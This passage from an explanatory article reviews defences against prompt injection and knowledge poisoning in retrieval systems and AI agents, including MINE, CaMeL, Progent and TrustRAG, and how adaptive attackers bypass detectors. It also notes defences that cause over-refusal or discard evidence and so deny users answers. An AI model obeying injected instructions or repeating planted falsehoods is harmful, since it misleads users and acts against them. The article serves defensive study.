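| 10 | 99.3% | 58.3% | 10.1 seconds |
| 20 | 99.4% | 84.8% | 50.0 seconds |

TRACE raises an alarm when influential words recur in a fixed number of retrieved documents, which happens by chance more often as the number of documents grows. Retrieving more documents is also a partial defence against PoisonedRAG, so operators who combine the two defences would need to recalibrate TRACE for longer lists to avoid more false alarms.

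Genuine documents often agree as well, and TRACE detects agreement without checking whether the shared claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of search results in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised a false alarm 39% of the time.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. Suppose attackers target 100 out of 100,000 questions. TRACE would catch 88 of the attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms. A detector with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, roughly the rates reported for RevPRAG, would catch 98 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. TRACE's false alarms would make it a poor basis for blocking answers automatically, and Chen, Chen and colleagues recommend it as a first screen before a closer check.

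### MINE and relevant sentences

MINE makes no attempt to detect attacks. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, split the retrieved text into spans of about a sentence and keep a set of spans that match the question and resemble one another. An order to write an advertisement, hidden in an article about a building, does neither. For a question *q* and a set of spans *S*, the score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1-\text{sim}(q,S)^2\right)-\alpha\,\text{Var}(S)$$

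where sim(*q*, *S*) is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the spans, Var(*S*) measures how far the spans are spread around that average, and *α* sets how much the spread counts. A similarity of 0.6 makes the first term 0.22, and a similarity of 0.8 makes it 0.51. Phan and colleagues call this term mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under their approximation, however, it is only a rescaled cosine similarity.

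The second term distinguishes MINE from ordinary ranking. On a small Llama model, adding this term reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 12.0% to 0.5%.

On Llama 3.1 70B, five kinds of injected instruction succeeded 70% of the time on average with no defence and 0.6% with MINE. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, a common and easy precaution, reduced the rate only to 29%. MINE barely lowered accuracy when there was no attack, from 92.5% to 92.2%, though Phan and colleagues report this for only one model and one set of questions. With texts of about 4,000 words, MINE was also faster than the two other defences they timed, because the model had less text to process.

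In tests, an adaptive attacker who knew MINE's algorithm and all its settings succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy fell to 65%. The same attack succeeded at least 90% of the time without a defence, so MINE still helped a lot. However, a system with access to sensitive data could not rely on it alone.

MINE also worked when an agent's tools returned malicious instructions, with attacks succeeding 0.1% of the time on a Qwen model and 2.1% on Llama 3.1 70B. On Llama, however, the share of responses in a usable format fell from 98.8% to 90.2%. Phan and colleagues warn that the method relies on well-formed prose and may split code or tables badly, which is a limitation for agents.

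MINE is not meant to stop false facts. Phan and colleagues treat knowledge poisoning as a different problem, since a passage that answers the question falsely is on topic by design. MINE could even make such a passage more prominent, because it puts the most relevant spans first.

### Training the model and limiting the agent

Developers can try to train a model to ignore injected instructions that reach it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) describes two kinds of training for this. One teaches the model to give priority to messages from more trusted sources, such as the developer. The other marks part of the prompt as data and teaches the model not to follow instructions there. For example, a model trained this way should be able to summarise an email without following instructions in it.

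This training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't stop the model from relying on a wrong date or an invented company policy, because the user wanted the model to use the information in the document.

A stricter approach assumes that untrusted text may fool the model, and limits the actions that can follow. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against a set of rules before taking it.

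Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find a colleague's address in an email and send that colleague the meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that deletes files, because the program was complete before either model read the email. The email can still supply a wrong address. The software would stop the message only if a rule required addresses to come from a trusted source, such as the company directory.

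Simple permissions follow the same principle, although EchoLeak showed that such limits can have gaps.

Designs of this kind do little to prevent false answers. If a user asks for a summary of a source that contains a falsehood, the agent can repeat it without breaking any rule. These designs also depend on correctly identifying which actions the user intended, which is difficult when the request is vague.

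### Tests against attackers who adapt

Researchers often evaluate these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Its injected instructions are fixed, so a detector can score well by recognising their wording. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against an attacker who can revise the instructions. This attacker cannot see the model or the defence and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

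The tests covered ten defences and five models. PIGuard, one of the detectors that also missed most plausible-looking memory attacks, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on this agent, but only Progent also held up against the adaptive ones. Progent restricts which tools the agent may use and how, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection.

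The attacker in AutoDojo needs to try many versions of an attack and see which ones work. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who redirects payments can easily count the successful attempts. It is fair to assume the attacker gets this feedback in some attacks, but one who plants a single email in a company's mailbox may never find out what happened to it.

Attackers with more access succeed even more often. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Few real attackers have all of these advantages, so these results show the worst case, while AutoDojo's results are closer to an ordinary case.

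The user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests that specify everything, requests that name the action but leave the details to a document, and requests that leave even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often with the last kind. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requires, following the email's instructions is the task, and the text alone may not show which instructions are legitimate. Ma and colleagues note that people often delegate work this loosely.

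They conclude that most existing defences either make the agent much less useful or leave it insecure. Progent's good result suggests that restricting actions is the more dependable defence against injected instructions, at least when the user has said clearly what the agent should do.

### A blocked false answer is not yet a correct one

A defence can lower the attack success rate and still leave users without correct answers. The defended system may refuse to answer, give a vague reply or make a new mistake. It may also give the attacker's answer to a question that the undefended system got right.

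To measure this, Dahal and Xiong recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without a defence. They then counted how many of the attacker's answers each defence prevented and how many it introduced:

$$\text{net reduction} = \text{prevented} - \text{introduced}$$

TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and uses the model's own knowledge to settle conflicts. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, it prevented 20 false answers but introduced 20 others, so the total number of false answers stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented answers would have made this look like a one-third reduction.

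These counts came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, and that method was misleading too. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 supposed introductions, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore produced a real but modest net reduction of 10.

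The scoring method can also change which defence looks best. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the text search found the attacker's answer in 42 responses with the keyword vote and 46 with TrustRAG. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false claim, it counted 20 with the keyword vote and 7 with TrustRAG. The second method is a better measure of whether the attack worked, and it agreed with human reviewers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict.

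TrustRAG held up better than the vote with five planted passages per question. Among the clearly judged answers, its endorsement rates were 10% on HotpotQA and 3% on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that TrustRAG can fall back on what the model already knows, which helps only with facts the model learned in training.

In Dahal and Xiong's tests, adding a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements of the false answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, a general instruction to verify evidence helped GPT-5.4 a little. Dahal and Xiong's main model was the much weaker Llama 3 8B, and they don't explain why the warning made results worse.

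These counts don't measure whether the defended answers were correct. Dahal and Xiong used the judging model to check answers to 200 ordinary questions from each dataset, with no attack. With TrustRAG, its verdict was undecided for 147 HotpotQA answers and 139 Natural Questions answers, compared with 80 and 66 with no defence. Its verdicts on correctness also matched those of human reviewers only about half the time, counting undecided verdicts as disagreements. It is therefore unknown whether TrustRAG preserves good answers, but the large number of unclear ones is a bad sign.

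Ranking defences by attack success alone can favour one that is almost useless. In the MINE experiments, the detector that had been MINE's strongest competitor let none of the adaptive attacks succeed on short texts, but the model answered only 6.2% of the questions correctly because the detector had removed the evidence along with the attack. MINE let 4.8% of the attacks succeed, but the model answered 85.5% of the questions correctly.

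Refusing to answer can still be the right choice. A medical assistant that finds two contradictory records should report the contradiction, because a missing answer there is much better than a false one. But an attacker who can make a customer help desk refuse every question about refunds has already done damage, even if no customer reads a false answer.
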